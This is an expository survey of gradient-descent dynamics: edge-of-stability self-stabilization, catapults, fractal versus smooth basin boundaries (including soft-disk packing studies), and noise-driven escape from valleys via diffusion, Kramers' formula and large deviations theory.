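While x is small, s rises. Once s is positive, the oscillation grows, and when |x| exceeds √(2α/β), s starts to fall. Eventually s becomes negative and the oscillation shrinks. Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization. This feedback requires a direction along which the sharpness changes. The double well has no second parameter to provide one, so above η = 1 its iterate keeps oscillating.

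Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives an example with two parameters:

f(x, y) = (y + x)x²/2 − ε(x + y).

The line x = 0 is approximately the floor of a valley that slopes gently downwards as y grows. The curvature across the floor is y, so the valley narrows as it descends. Each step changes y by η(ε − x²/2). With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, y at first rises by about 0.003 per step. Once y passes the threshold of 6.67, the oscillation in x grows. When |x| exceeds √(2ε) ≈ 0.14, y starts to fall. After some fluctuations, y settles near the threshold.

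Self-stabilization can fail. If the term −εx is missing, x becomes extremely small before y reaches the threshold. The oscillation then takes so long to grow that y rises far past the threshold. In Berthier's run with ε = 0.03, the delayed push was so strong that the iterate diverged. Damian and colleagues warn that training may also diverge if the initial sharpness is far above 2/η. Their theorem covers a single unstable direction and a limited number of steps, of order 1/(η√α).

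### The path along the valley floor

Averaging out the oscillation leaves a smooth path. When the sharpness is at 2/η and ordinary descent would raise it, Cohen and colleagues describe this path by

dθ/dt = −∇f − (σ²/2)∇S, with σ² = 2α/β.

Here σ² is the average of x², and it takes the only value that keeps the sharpness constant. When the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation becomes ordinary gradient flow. This equation is called the central flow. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes it as gradient flow constrained to points whose sharpness is at most 2/η.

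In the Vision Transformer run, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but drifted far from gradient flow. The formula for σ² also predicted the average size of the oscillation. The derivation of the central flow is informal, and Cohen and colleagues found that the flow becomes less accurate at very large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. Berthier derives the central flow as a limit for a very steep valley with a gently sloping floor, but describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

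The step size η sets both how fast the iterate moves and how sharp the valley floor can become. Doubling η halves this sharpness limit, which can send the iterate to a different part of the floor.

When several directions are at the threshold, the motion is less regular. Berthier shows that, in general, no steady oscillation can then keep all the large eigenvalues fixed, so the fluctuations persist. *Edge Flow* (2026), which models the size of the oscillation with a separate equation, reports that the sharpness of gradient descent in this case settles somewhat above 2/η.

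Farid measured the same excess in a small one-block transformer trained with the full gradient on sequences from a random Markov chain. In 26 runs, between two and six eigenvalues were above 2/η at every iterate examined, and the sharpness was 5% to 14% above it. Yet the average curvature along the steps equalled 2/η to within 0.2%. A simple oscillation shows why, because if each step reverses the gradient g, the gradient changes by −2g over a displacement of −ηg, and the curvature along the step is 2/η. The step mixes several directions, and some of them can be sharper than this average. Sharpness slightly above 2/η therefore does not by itself indicate that training will diverge.

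### The catapult

Some networks start training with a sharpness above 2/η. The loss then rises sharply within a few steps, but instead of diverging, the iterate can land in a flatter region where training is stable. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult mechanism in 2020. *Catapults in SGD* (2023) defines it by a sharp rise and fast fall in the loss, together with a drop in a measure of curvature, which raises the largest stable step size. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that, in simplified networks trained with minibatches, a large drop in curvature is exponentially unlikely without such a spike.

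Farid works through the mechanism on the halved two-weight loss with η = 0.95, where the stability threshold is 2.11. The run starts near (1.6, 0.4), where v² + w² is about 2.7. The loss rises from 0.064 to 0.66 in two steps, and the run then settles at a minimum with sharpness 2.01. The large bounces bring the weights closer in magnitude because each step multiplies v² − w² by 1 − η²(vw − 1)².

The iterate stays in the same valley during this catapult, even though the loss rises above 0.5, the height of the pass. The line v + w = 0 separates the valleys, and each step multiplies v + w by 1 − η(vw − 1). The iterate therefore crosses the line only when this factor is negative, which requires vw to exceed 1 + 1/η ≈ 2.05, and vw never gets that large in this run.

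Starting from a sharper minimum can send the iterate into a different valley. The point (1.9, 0.53) lies almost exactly on the curve of positive minima, at a sharpness of about 3.9. With the same η, the oscillation grows until the iterate reaches about (1.73, 1.55) on the sixth step, where vw is 2.68. The seventh step takes it to about (−0.75, −1.21), and it then settles on the curve of negative minima. The same instability can move an iterate along its valley or into another one, and one can't tell which happened from a spike in the loss.

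### Another valley or another part of the same one

At the edge of stability, the theory mostly suggests that gradient descent stays within one valley. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow, which is the averaged path of the iterates. If this path starts below the pass out of its valley, it therefore cannot cross it. The iterates themselves bounce up the walls, which raises their average loss by about σ²/η when one direction is at the threshold. If even the largest bounces stay well below the pass, they should not carry the iterates out. Early in training, however, the loss may be higher than many passes, and this argument then does not rule out leaving the valley.

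Two points on the same flat valley floor can be far apart, so the growing distance between gradient descent and gradient flow does not show whether gradient descent has left the valley. The loss between the two points is more informative. In their second experiment, Mohtashami and colleagues measured the loss on straight lines from the start of the small-step run to points on the large-step run. The loss rose along the lines to early points, as it would if the iterate were climbing out of a sharp region, and fell along the lines to later points.

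There is no ridge between the two places along those later lines, which weakens the case that the large steps reached another valley. This does not prove that both places are in the same valley, because gradient flow need not follow a straight line. A direct test would be to continue gradient descent from both places with very small steps and check whether a low-loss path connects the end points. Mohtashami and colleagues returned to small steps after 400 large ones but did not report such a comparison.

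## When basin boundaries are smooth and when they are fractal

How well a starting point predicts the end of a run depends on the shape of the boundaries between basins. A smooth boundary looks flat under enough magnification, while a fractal one shows new detail at every magnification. As a result, runs that start near a fractal boundary can end in several different places, however small the margin of error in the starting point.

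The box-counting dimension measures this roughness. Cover the boundary with boxes of side ε, and let N(ε) be the number of boxes needed. The dimension is

D = lim log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε → 0.

For a smooth curve in the plane, halving ε doubles the number of boxes, so D = 1. The Koch snowflake, a fractal curve, needs four times as many boxes each time ε is divided by three, so D = log 4/log 3 ≈ 1.26. With d parameters, a smooth boundary has dimension d − 1.

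If we know a starting point only to within ε, our prediction of which minimum it reaches can be wrong only if the point lies within about ε of a basin boundary. Such points fill roughly N(ε) boxes of volume εᵈ, so their share of the space is proportional to ε^(d−D), or ε^(2−D) in the plane. Liang and Montúfar use this relation, which dates from research on chaotic systems in the 1980s, to link fractal boundaries to unpredictability.

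| Boundary dimension | Effect of a start ten times more exact | Gain in exactness needed for a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | errors fall to 10% | 10 times |
| 1.25 | errors fall to 18% | 22 times |
| 1.5 | errors fall to 32% | 100 times |
| 1.9 | errors fall to 79% | 10 billion times |

These are averages over many starting points. For a single starting point near a fractal boundary, measuring its position more precisely may not rule out any of the minima it could reach.

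Under gradient flow, basin boundaries are smooth in the standard cases. *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape* (2012) proves, under regularity conditions on the loss, that the boundary of a minimum's basin consists of the smooth stable manifolds of other points with zero gradient. Gradient descent with a large step lacks this guarantee because its update can map different points to the same point.

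### A smooth edge with unpredictable destinations

For their loss ½(uᵀv − y)², Liang and Montúfar also work out exactly when gradient descent converges. Let r = uᵀv − y be the error and let S = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², which is the sharpness at a minimum. They prove that the critical step size for almost every start is

η* = min{ 1/|y|, 8/(S + √(S² − 16yr)) }.

Gradient descent converges to a minimum if the step size is below η*, but not if it is above. For example, if each vector has one weight, y = 1 and the start is (3, 0), then S = 9 and r = −1, so η* = 8/(9 + √97) ≈ 0.424. When both weights equal some u above √3, the formula reduces to 2/(u² − 1), the step size above which gradient descent diverges in the double well.

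For a fixed step size with η|y| < 1, the same result determines which starts converge. Apart from a set of measure zero, they are the points where

S − ηyr < 4/η.

This region is an ellipsoid, so its boundary is smooth. The proof uses the quantity Q = S + √(S² − 16yr), which never increases when a step starts inside the ellipsoid and always increases when a step starts outside it.

The smooth edge separates starts that converge from starts that don't, but it doesn't show which minimum a converging start reaches. With y = 1 and η = 0.42, the edge crosses the horizontal axis at about 3.0173. Gradient descent gives very different results from four starts near that point.

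| Start | Crossings of the line u + v = 0 | Outcome | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2 | positive minima | 2.46 |
| (3.01, 0) | 2 | positive minima | 2.08 |
| (3.015, 0) | 3 | negative minima | 3.46 |
| (3.02, 0) | – | diverges | – |

Under gradient flow, all four starts lead to the curve of positive minima, and they end at almost the same point on it.

Liang and Montúfar prove that every ball around an edge point, however small, contains starts that converge to minima of every possible size and, when y is not zero, starts that converge to the saddle at the origin. Some of these outcomes need an exactly chosen start, because a minimum with sharpness above 2/η attracts only a set of measure zero. But a second theorem shows that, for any interval of sharpness between 2|y|, the lowest value on the set of minima, and 2/η, every small ball around an edge point contains a set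 of starts with positive volume that end in that interval. For η = 0.42 and y = 1, a random start near the edge can therefore end at any sharpness from 2 to 4.76.

### How the update folds space

The motion on the edge itself explains this mixing. One step of gradient descent changes the error to

r⁺ = r(1 − ηS) + η²r²(r + y).

On the edge, ηS = 4 + η²yr. Substituting this and writing z = ηr gives

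z⁺ = z³ − 3z.

The target y no longer appears, and the new point also lies on the edge. As z rises from −2 to 2, z⁺ rises from −2 to 2, falls back to −2 and rises to 2 again, so one step stretches the interval and folds it into three layers. With z = 2 cos φ, the rule becomes 2 cos φ → 2 cos 3φ. Each step triples the angle φ, as in the double well at η = 2.

An iterate that starts just inside the edge follows this motion for a while before moving inwards. Each step enlarges small differences between starting points, and the folds bring distant points close together. Neighbouring starting points can therefore leave the edge at different times and places, and end at different minima.

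Topological entropy measures how fast such differences multiply. Two runs of n steps are distinguishable if they are more than some small distance apart at one or more steps. If the number of distinguishable runs grows like e^(hn), the entropy is h, in the limit as that distance shrinks to zero. Liang and Montúfar prove that h is at least log 3 for this loss when η|y| < 1, so the number of distinguishable runs at least triples with each step. They also show that gradient descent has cycles of every length. Almost every start inside the ellipsoid still converges, so neither result means that a typical run is chaotic forever.

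The update cannot fold space where η is below 1/L, as in the proof of saddle avoidance. This loss has no single L for the whole space, so folding always occurs far enough from the origin, but the edge moves outward as the step size falls. It lies roughly 2/√η from the origin, or about 20 for η = 0.01 and 200 for η = 0.0001.

Folding can also occur with other losses. For networks with polynomial activation functions and a polynomial loss, Liang and Montúfar prove that, for all but finitely many step sizes, the gradient descent update is a covering map on each piece of the space that remains after removing a set of measure zero. A covering map can send several separate regions onto the same region, so it allows folding. To produce the same chaos, the update must also stretch some region over all of itself, and that region must contain a basin boundary. Liang and Montúfar leave open when this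 happens in general networks.

They also prove a result for products of matrices. If columns of the two weight matrices with different indices start orthogonal to one another, each pair of columns with the same index evolves independently, following the rule for ½(uᵀv − y)² with its own target. Starting both matrices at multiples of the identity, a common choice in theoretical work, meets this condition.

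### Regularization makes the edge fractal

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights, here (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), which replaces the unbounded set of minima with a bounded one. With one weight in each vector and 0 < λ < |y|, only two minima remain. Liang and Montúfar prove that the edge of the convergence region nevertheless becomes self-similar if λ is at most the smaller of 1/η − |y| and 1/(2η).

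Two numbers, uᵀv and S, are enough to determine whether gradient descent converges from a given start. Plotted in these coordinates, the boundary between starts that converge and those that don't consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. For y = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, its estimated box-counting dimension is 1.249, close to that of the Koch snowflake. The exponent in the prediction rule is then 0.751, so knowing the start ten times more precisely reduces the error rate to about 18% of its previous value.

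The case y = 0 shows where the detail comes from. If v is exactly zero, the error is also zero, and only the penalty moves u. Each step multiplies u by 1 − ηλ, so the iterate converges to the minimum at the origin from any distance. Starting points with a very small product uᵀv also converge, as long as the product shrinks exponentially as S grows. The convergence region therefore has thin spikes that extend to infinity. Because the update folds the edge over itself three times, each spike has smaller copies elsewhere on the edge, and those copies have copies of their own. Without regularization, the update folds the edge in the same way, but the ellipsoid's edge is smooth and has no spikes to copy.

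Regularization also leaves the choice of minimum unpredictable near the edge. From any start that converges, gradient descent reaches either the nearest global minimum or the farthest one, and both kinds of start lie arbitrarily close to infinitely many points on the edge. For almost every start, however, gradient descent converges if the step size η is below 8/(4λ + Q), and it reaches the nearest minimum if η is below half that value. For the start (3, 0) with y = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the two limits are about 0.42 and 0.21.

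Liang and Montúfar looked for the same patterns in a three-layer network with rectified linear units, which they trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images. They varied the starting weights across a random plane and ran 3,000 steps of full gradient descent with weight decay. The starting points that led to good solutions, poor solutions and divergence were intricately interleaved. Their theorems do not cover such a network, so the evidence here is only visual.

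### Boundaries between settings

Another fractal boundary in neural network training separates step sizes instead of starting points. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a network with 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units. The two layers had separate step sizes, while the starting weights and data stayed the same. Each pixel of a 4,096 × 4,096 image represented one pair of step sizes, and its colour showed whether training converged or diverged within 500 or 1,000 steps. Sohl-Dickstein zoomed in on the boundary by a factor of two about 50 times and found new detail across more than ten orders of magnitude.

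The pattern appeared in all six conditions, which included rectified linear units, a purely linear network, a single data point and minibatches of 16. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports estimated dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, with 1.55 for minibatch training. Sohl-Dickstein was surprised that minibatch noise did not blur the fine detail. Some parts of the boundary are not fractal. If the first layer's step size is tiny, only the second layer learns, and the problem becomes linear regression, whose boundary is simple.

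Sohl-Dickstein compares the result with the Mandelbrot and Julia sets, two fractals produced by repeating the rule z → z² + c. The Mandelbrot set comes from varying c with the starting z fixed, and a Julia set comes from varying the starting z with c fixed. The network images are mostly like the Mandelbrot set because they vary training settings. In one condition, an axis of the image was the average value of the initial weights, which changes the start along only one direction. In every condition the boundary separates convergence from divergence, so the images do not establish that the boundary between two valleys is fractal.

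Farid repeated the experiment with eight data points and found that the boundary was still jagged after 25-fold magnification. The effect doesn't require a network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a cosine ripple to simple losses and finds that the boundary turns fractal once the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex. It also notes that a box count can miss a fractal boundary that occupies a very narrow range of step sizes.

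### Packings of soft disks

Packings of soft particles allow a direct comparison between the valleys of gradient flow and the basins that practical methods produce. The parameters are the positions of N disks, and the loss is their energy, which rises when disks overlap. At high density the disks jam, meaning they press against their neighbours and cannot rearrange without raising the energy. Each jammed arrangement is a minimum, and the number of minima is extremely large.

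Several studies had reported fractal basins in soft sphere packings. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2026), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, tested whether this was an artifact of the numerical methods. They followed the gradient flow with CVODE, a differential equation solver that adjusts its step size and uses an implicit scheme. Such schemes remain stable when some directions are much steeper than others, as happens near jamming. For each packing size, they tightened the solver's error tolerance until the minima it found stopped changing.

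Suryadevara and colleagues compared CVODE with two optimizers that are standard in this field. FIRE uses momentum, while L-BFGS estimates the curvature from past gradients and uses it to choose longer steps. Both find a minimum quickly, but neither follows the flow's path. They drew 10,000 random starts for packings of 8 to 4,096 disks and counted how often each method reached the same minimum as the flow.

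The accuracy of FIRE and L-BFGS fell exponentially as the number of disks grew. Above about 64 disks, they almost never found the right minimum. With 128 disks, neither optimizer reached the right minimum from any of the starting points in an 800 × 800 slice.

Plain gradient descent was more accurate but also failed in larger packings. Suryadevara and colleagues used a version that shortens its step whenever the gradient turns too sharply. With a fixed limit on the turning angle, its accuracy approached zero above 128 disks. A stricter limit kept the accuracy at 98% but made the method far slower than CVODE. CVODE is slower than the two optimizers, and its running time for N disks grows roughly as N^(5/2), while theirs grows roughly as N^(3/2). With eight times as many disks, CVODE therefore takes about 180 times as long, and the optimizers take about 23 times as long.

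They then measured the boundaries in two-dimensional slices for 128 disks. The table gives the average box-counting dimension of the ten largest basins in a slice, with 95% confidence intervals. Density is the total area of the disks divided by the area of the box, and jamming begins at a density of about 0.84.

| Method | Density 0.90 | Density 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| CVODE | 1.17 ± 0.05 | 1.10 ± 0.08 |
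| Gradient descent | 1.16 ± 0.06 | not measured |
| FIRE | 1.24 ± 0.09 | 1.33 ± 0.09 |
| L-BFGS | 1.34 ± 0.05 | 1.40 ± 0.09 |

The optimizers raise the dimension from about 1.1 to about 1.3. Their values also increase near jamming, unlike CVODE's. An earlier comparison of these basins with a known fractal reported a dimension close to 1.3, similar to the optimizers' result.

Gradient descent assigned large regions of the slice to the wrong minima, but its boundaries were as smooth as CVODE's, so a method can misplace a boundary without making it rough.

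The box counts alone do not prove that the flow's boundaries are smooth. CVODE's interval at density 0.90 lies slightly above 1, and an image cannot show detail smaller than its pixels. The case for smooth basins also depends on measurements of their size and shape.

### Basin sizes and tentacles

A fractal has no typical length, so the sizes of its parts often follow a power law. *Basins of Attraction in the Jamming Energy Landscape Have Power-Law Length Distributions*, a conference abstract, reports such a law for the lengths that basins cut from random lines. Suryadevara and colleagues made the same kind of measurement with CVODE, using ten lines of a million points each for 16 disks and then magnifying every boundary a hundred times. But the lengths they found were log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the lengths followed a bell curve.

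A broad log-normal distribution is easy to mistake for a power law. Its density for a length ℓ is proportional to

(1/ℓ) exp(−(ln ℓ − m)²/(2s²)),

where m and s are the mean and spread of ln ℓ. When s is large, the exponential changes slowly, so over a wide range the density looks like 1/ℓ. Earlier studies had found log-normal volumes too, and Suryadevara and colleagues suggest that reports of power-law volumes came from samples that captured only the tail.

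The basins are smooth but far from round. Most of a basin's volume lies far from the minimum, in long extensions that researchers call tentacles. A high-dimensional cube similarly has nearly all of its volume in its corners. A packing of 16 disks has 30 free parameters, and the largest ball that fits inside a 30-dimensional cube fills only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it. Suryadevara and colleagues measured the width of a basin at different distances from its minimum and found that the tentacles narrow more slowly than a cube's corners do.

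The optimizers become inaccurate where the tentacles begin. FIRE was accurate for starts within the largest ball that fits inside a basin, but its accuracy fell soon after the starts left that ball. Both optimizers overestimated the volumes of the large basins measured. Since all the basins together fill a fixed space, other basins must appear too small. FIRE and L-BFGS found only minima that the flow could also reach, but they found them with different probabilities, and the average energy of their minima was slightly lower. The choice of method therefore changes both the minimum reached from a given start and the probability of reaching each minimum from a random start.

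To check whether the errors were peculiar to disks, Suryadevara and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on Lennard-Jones particles in three dimensions, which attract each other at a distance and repel strongly when close. The accuracy of FIRE and L-BFGS again fell quickly, starting at around ten particles. With 128 particles and starts drawn at a high temperature, no start in the slice reached the correct minimum. At a lower temperature, where starts lie closer to minima, the optimizers' slices matched the flow's much better. The optimizers therefore make the same errors in a very different system, but boundary dimension was measured only for disks.

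### Why small errors change the destination

Bautista and Corwin (2025), in *Numerically Discovered Inherent States are Always Protocol Dependent in Jammed Packings*, concluded that finding the minimum that gradient flow reaches is impossible in practice for packings of more than about 64 particles. They ran gradient descent with fixed steps between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² from 1,000 random starts in each packing. For each start, they looked for the largest step size below which every run reached the same minimum as the run with the smallest step. This threshold fell with the number of particles, faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential.

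They attribute this to each path passing close to many saddles. In one packing of 16 disks, they compared two runs whose step sizes differed by only 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The runs followed the same path to a saddle with one negative eigenvalue, then separated towards different minima. Every saddle on the path has a critical step size at which runs separate in this way, and a run is safe only if its step size is below the smallest of these. More particles usually mean more saddles, which lowers the limit on the step size.

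Later measurements fit this account. Bautista and Corwin (2026), in *Slow Dynamics and the Geometry of Jammed Packings*, tracked the Hessian along descent paths from 100 random starts. The number of negative eigenvalues fell steadily, and the force pointed mainly along directions of positive curvature. A path moving towards a saddle along the boundary between two basins would behave this way. In two dimensions, a random start is usually well inside a valley, but in high dimension most starts are near some boundary, and their paths stay near one for much of the descent. The earlier estimate near a single saddle showed that a start closer to the boundary needs a smaller step.

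Even a smooth boundary makes the destination sensitive to small changes if the path runs very close to it. This also explains gradient descent's result in the disk slices, where the boundaries looked smooth but lay in the wrong places.

The two groups disagree about whether the flow's minimum can be found. Bautista and Corwin expected adaptive steps to help only slightly, because most of the computation takes place near saddles. But they tested only fixed steps, and they used the minimum reached with the smallest step as their reference. Suryadevara and colleagues found that different solvers converge to the same path as their tolerances tighten, and they consider CVODE practical for up to about 1,000 disks. Their evidence is stronger, and it suggests that the barrier at 64 particles is a limitation of simple fixed-step descent.

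### Fractal basins without steps

The disk study shows that much of the fractality reported in particle systems came from the method of descent. This does not conflict with Liang and Montúfar's theorem, which concerns different sets. Their sets B_η are the true basins of gradient descent with a large step, and these can have fractal edges. Likewise, FIRE's scattered basins correctly describe where FIRE ends. But neither kind of basin reliably shows which valley a starting point lies in.

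The word "fractal" also causes confusion because it can describe how basins are nested as well as the shape of their boundaries. *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (2014) uses it for a hierarchy in which large basins contain smaller ones, which contain still smaller ones. A landscape can have this hierarchy even if every boundary is smooth.

Basin boundaries can be fractal even without discrete steps. Farid gives the example of an oscillator with two wells and a periodic push. When the push is weak, a smooth curve separates the starting points that settle in the left well from those that settle in the right. Making the push two and a half times as strong turns the boundary fractal, although the equation of motion is smooth. The oscillator isn't a gradient flow, because it has momentum and receives energy from outside.

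Gradient flow on a smooth loss can also have a fractal set of boundaries. Take the Cantor set, which remains after removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Let the loss be 0 on this set, and in each removed gap from a to b let

f(x) = −exp(−1/((x − a)(b − x))).

This function has derivatives of every order, even on the Cantor set, because it becomes extremely flat near the ends of each gap. Each gap is the valley of a single minimum at its centre. The boundaries of the valleys accumulate on the Cantor set, whose dimension is log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63, whereas a finite number of boundary points would have dimension 0. The example needs infinitely many minima in a bounded interval, which a non-constant analytic loss in one variable cannot have. It is also very delicate, since even the deepest valley is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶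 deep.

Suryadevara and colleagues acknowledge that smooth forces alone do not rule out fractal basins, and they cite two less artificial cases. One comes from constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet many conditions at once. Researchers have turned such problems into a smooth descent whose only attractors are fixed points, and reported fractal basins in some regimes. The other is the random Lorentz gas, a simplified model of jamming in which a single particle moves among randomly placed obstacles. In *The geometry of jamming algorithms in the random Lorentz gas*, Folena, Charbonneau and colleagues (2025) studied this model with a family of methods similar to gradient descent, and Suryadevara and colleagues cite their finding that its large basins are fractal. Why the fractal structure should disappear in packings of many particles remains an open question.

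## How noise carries an iterate out of a basin, and how long it takes

Without noise, the starting point and step size determine where gradient descent ends up, even if the basin boundary is fractal. Adding noise makes the end point random. The simplest case is Gaussian noise that is independent from step to step and has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point. Real minibatch noise varies with position and can have heavier tails, but the simple case shows what controls the time an iterate takes to leave a valley.

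### SGD as diffusion

One step of SGD with this noise is

θ⁺ = θ − η∇f(θ) + ησZ,

where the entries of Z are independent standard Gaussian numbers. As with minibatches, the noise in a unit of time adds up to a variance of about ησ² in each direction. For small η, the iterates therefore resemble a continuous random path,

dθ = −∇f(θ) dt + √(2D) dW, with D = ησ²/2.

Here W is Brownian motion, a random path whose displacement over a time t has variance t in each direction. This equation is the diffusion approximation. D measures how strongly the noise spreads the iterate. Physicists use the same equation to describe a particle in a thick fluid.

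Near a minimum with curvature λ, the pull of the gradient balances the noise when the variance of the iterate is D/λ. In the double well, where λ = 2, setting σ = 1 and η = 0.1 gives D = 0.05 and a variance of 0.025, so the iterate typically stays within about 0.16 of the minimum. The exact variance for SGD in a bowl of this curvature is D/(λ(1 − ηλ/2)) ≈ 0.028, so the approximation is 10% too low here. The error shrinks as η decreases.

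If the loss grows fast enough far from the origin, the probability density of the diffusion approaches a limit proportional to e^(−f(θ)/D). This limit is the same whichever valley the diffusion starts in. If two minima have equal curvature and one is lower by 0.1, then in the long run the diffusion spends about 7 times as long near the lower one when D = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as long when D = 0.01. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, prove a similar law for SGD itself. They add that the most visited minimum need not have the lowest loss, because the strength of the noise can differ between valleys.

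Early in a run, the starting point still matters a great deal. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, distinguish an early phase, in which the gradient dominates, from a later one, in which noise lets the iterate escape. They consider a ball around a minimum where the loss has curvature of at least λ in every direction, and prove that almost all the probability that starts in this ball stays inside a smaller ball whose radius shrinks like e^(−λt/2). The probability stays concentrated in this way for a time that grows only logarithmically as η divided by the batch size goes to zero.

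Noise is more likely to carry an iterate out of its basin if the iterate starts near the boundary. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) gives an exact formula for the probability that a one-parameter diffusion reaches one point before another. In the double well, an iterate that starts at u, near the top of the barrier, reaches +1 before −1 with approximately the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than u/√D. With D = 0.05, an iterate that starts at 0.1 reaches +1 first about 66% of the time. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this to 92%. Noise therefore blurs the basin boundary over a width of about √D, which shrinks only as the square root of the step size.

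### Kramers' formula

An iterate that has settled in a valley can leave only if noise carries it up to the rim. Hendrik Kramers derived the mean time for this in 1940, as part of a theory of chemical reactions. For a loss with one parameter, a minimum at u* and a top at z, the formula is

E[τ] ≈ 2π/√(f″(u*)|f″(z)|) · e^(Δf/D),

where Δf = f(z) − f(u*) is the barrier. Here τ is the time an iterate takes to go from u* to the minimum on the other side.

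The formula follows from the density near the top. Before the iterate leaves, its density in the valley is close to

√(f″(u*)/(2πD)) · e^(−(f(u)−f(u*))/D).

At the top this equals √(f″(u*)/(2πD)) · e^(−Δf/D), so a high barrier makes visits rare. To cross, the iterate must diffuse over a region around the top with an effective width of √(2πD/|f″(z)|). The crossing rate is the density at the top times D divided by this width, which comes to

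√(f″(u*)|f″(z)|)/(2π) · e^(−Δf/D).

The mean escape time is the inverse of the escape rate. A flatter barrier top takes longer to cross because noise can more easily push the iterate back where the slope is weak. A flatter minimum also delays escape because the iterate spreads over a wider region and reaches the barrier top less often.

With several parameters, the formula becomes

E[τ] ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) · √(|det H(z)|/det H(θ*)) · e^(Δf/D),

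where z is now the pass, H is the Hessian and λ₁ is its one negative eigenvalue at the pass. The determinants multiply the eigenvalues, so they compare the widths of the valley and the pass. A pass with low curvature sideways is wide, and more paths fit through it. For example, suppose the pass is half as curved as the minimum in each of 20 sideways directions and the other curvatures stay the same. The mean time then falls by a factor of 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000, as it would if the barrier were lower by about 7D. In high dimension the width of a pass can therefore matter as much as its height, unless D is very small.

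Berglund notes that a full proof for several parameters came only in 2004. The formula requires a small D and a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues at the minimum or the pass. If the minimum lies on a flat valley floor, det H(θ*) is zero and the formula gives an infinite time. If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at the pass, the formula wrongly gives a time of zero, and the correct factor depends on higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion.

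It also requires noise in every direction, while minibatch noise can be absent in some directions. Barbieri and colleagues bound the mean exit time when the noise is known to act along only one fixed direction. Their upper bound is exponential in 1/D but finite, so even this limited noise eventually drives the diffusion out of a bounded region. But the bounds are very loose. For the double well with D = 0.05, the bounds on the mean time to leave the interval from 0 to 2, starting at +1, are about 1.8 and 10⁴¹⁶ units of time. Kramers' formula gives about 330.

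### The noisy double well

The double well has curvature 2 at its minima, curvature −1 at the top and a barrier of 1/4. Kramers' formula gives a mean time of

E[τ] ≈ (2π/√2) · e^(0.25/D) ≈ 4.44 · e^(0.25/D).

Dividing by η converts this to steps. With σ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Step size η | D | Mean steps from one minimum to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 6,600 |
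| 0.05 | 0.025 | 2.0 million |
| 0.025 | 0.0125 | 86 billion |

The iterate first touches the top in about half this time, because from there it is as likely to fall back as to cross. The figures are approximate. For η = 0.1, Berglund's exact integral for the diffusion gives about 7,300 steps instead of 6,600, and the finite size of SGD's steps adds a further error that shrinks as η does.

Exit times vary widely between runs. When D is small, they follow an approximately exponential distribution, so the chance that a run is still in the valley after s times the mean exit time is about e^(−s). With η = 0.1, about 14% of runs reach the other minimum within 1,000 steps, and about 5% have still not reached it after 20,000. The time a run has already spent in the valley does not affect its chance of leaving in the next 1,000 steps.

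Halving η doubles the exponent. A run of 10,000 steps that starts at one minimum has about a 78% chance of reaching the other if η = 0.1, but only about a 0.5% chance if η = 0.05. At η = 0.022, the mean escape time exceeds a trillion steps. So if the noise variance is fixed, a modest cut in the step size is enough to make a run of any practical length settle around the same minimum it would reach without noise, unless it starts close to the basin's boundary.

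The fixed noise variance matters because the exponent depends on the product ησ². Doubling the batch size halves σ², which also raises the mean number of steps from 6,600 to about 1 million. Halving both the step size and the batch size keeps D at 0.05, so the mean escape time stays the same and the mean number of steps only doubles, to about 13,000.

### The cheapest path uphill

Kramers' formula gives the mean time but not the route. Large deviations theory, the study of very unlikely events, gives both the route and the exponent. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed it for diffusions around 1970. Their starting point is the probability that a random path stays close to a chosen path φ(t). To follow φ, the noise must supply the velocity φ′ + ∇f(φ), which cancels the downhill motion and adds the motion of φ. Over a short time dt, a Gaussian displacement of v dt has a probability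 proportional to e^(−‖v‖²dt/(4D)). Multiplying these factors along the path gives a probability of roughly

e^(−I(φ)/(2D)), with I(φ) = ½∫‖φ′ + ∇f(φ)‖² dt.

The integral I(φ) is the cost of the path. It is zero for gradient flow, which needs no help from the noise. For any other path, expanding the square gives

I(φ) = ½∫‖φ′ − ∇f(φ)‖² dt + 2[f(end) − f(start)].

The first term is never negative, and it is zero when the path climbs at the same speed as the flow would descend. The sum is therefore smallest when the path is gradient flow run backwards, where it equals twice the height climbed.

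Climbing at c times the speed of the reversed flow has an action of (c + 1)²Δf/(2c), which is smallest at c = 1. At half or double speed, the action is 2.25Δf instead of 2Δf. It is larger for a slower climb because the noise must oppose the gradient for longer, and for a faster climb because the noise must push harder.

To leave a valley as cheaply as possible, the iterate must go out over the lowest point of the rim, the pass. The probability that it does so within a fixed stretch of time is about

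e^(−Δf/D) = e^(−2Δf/(ησ²)).

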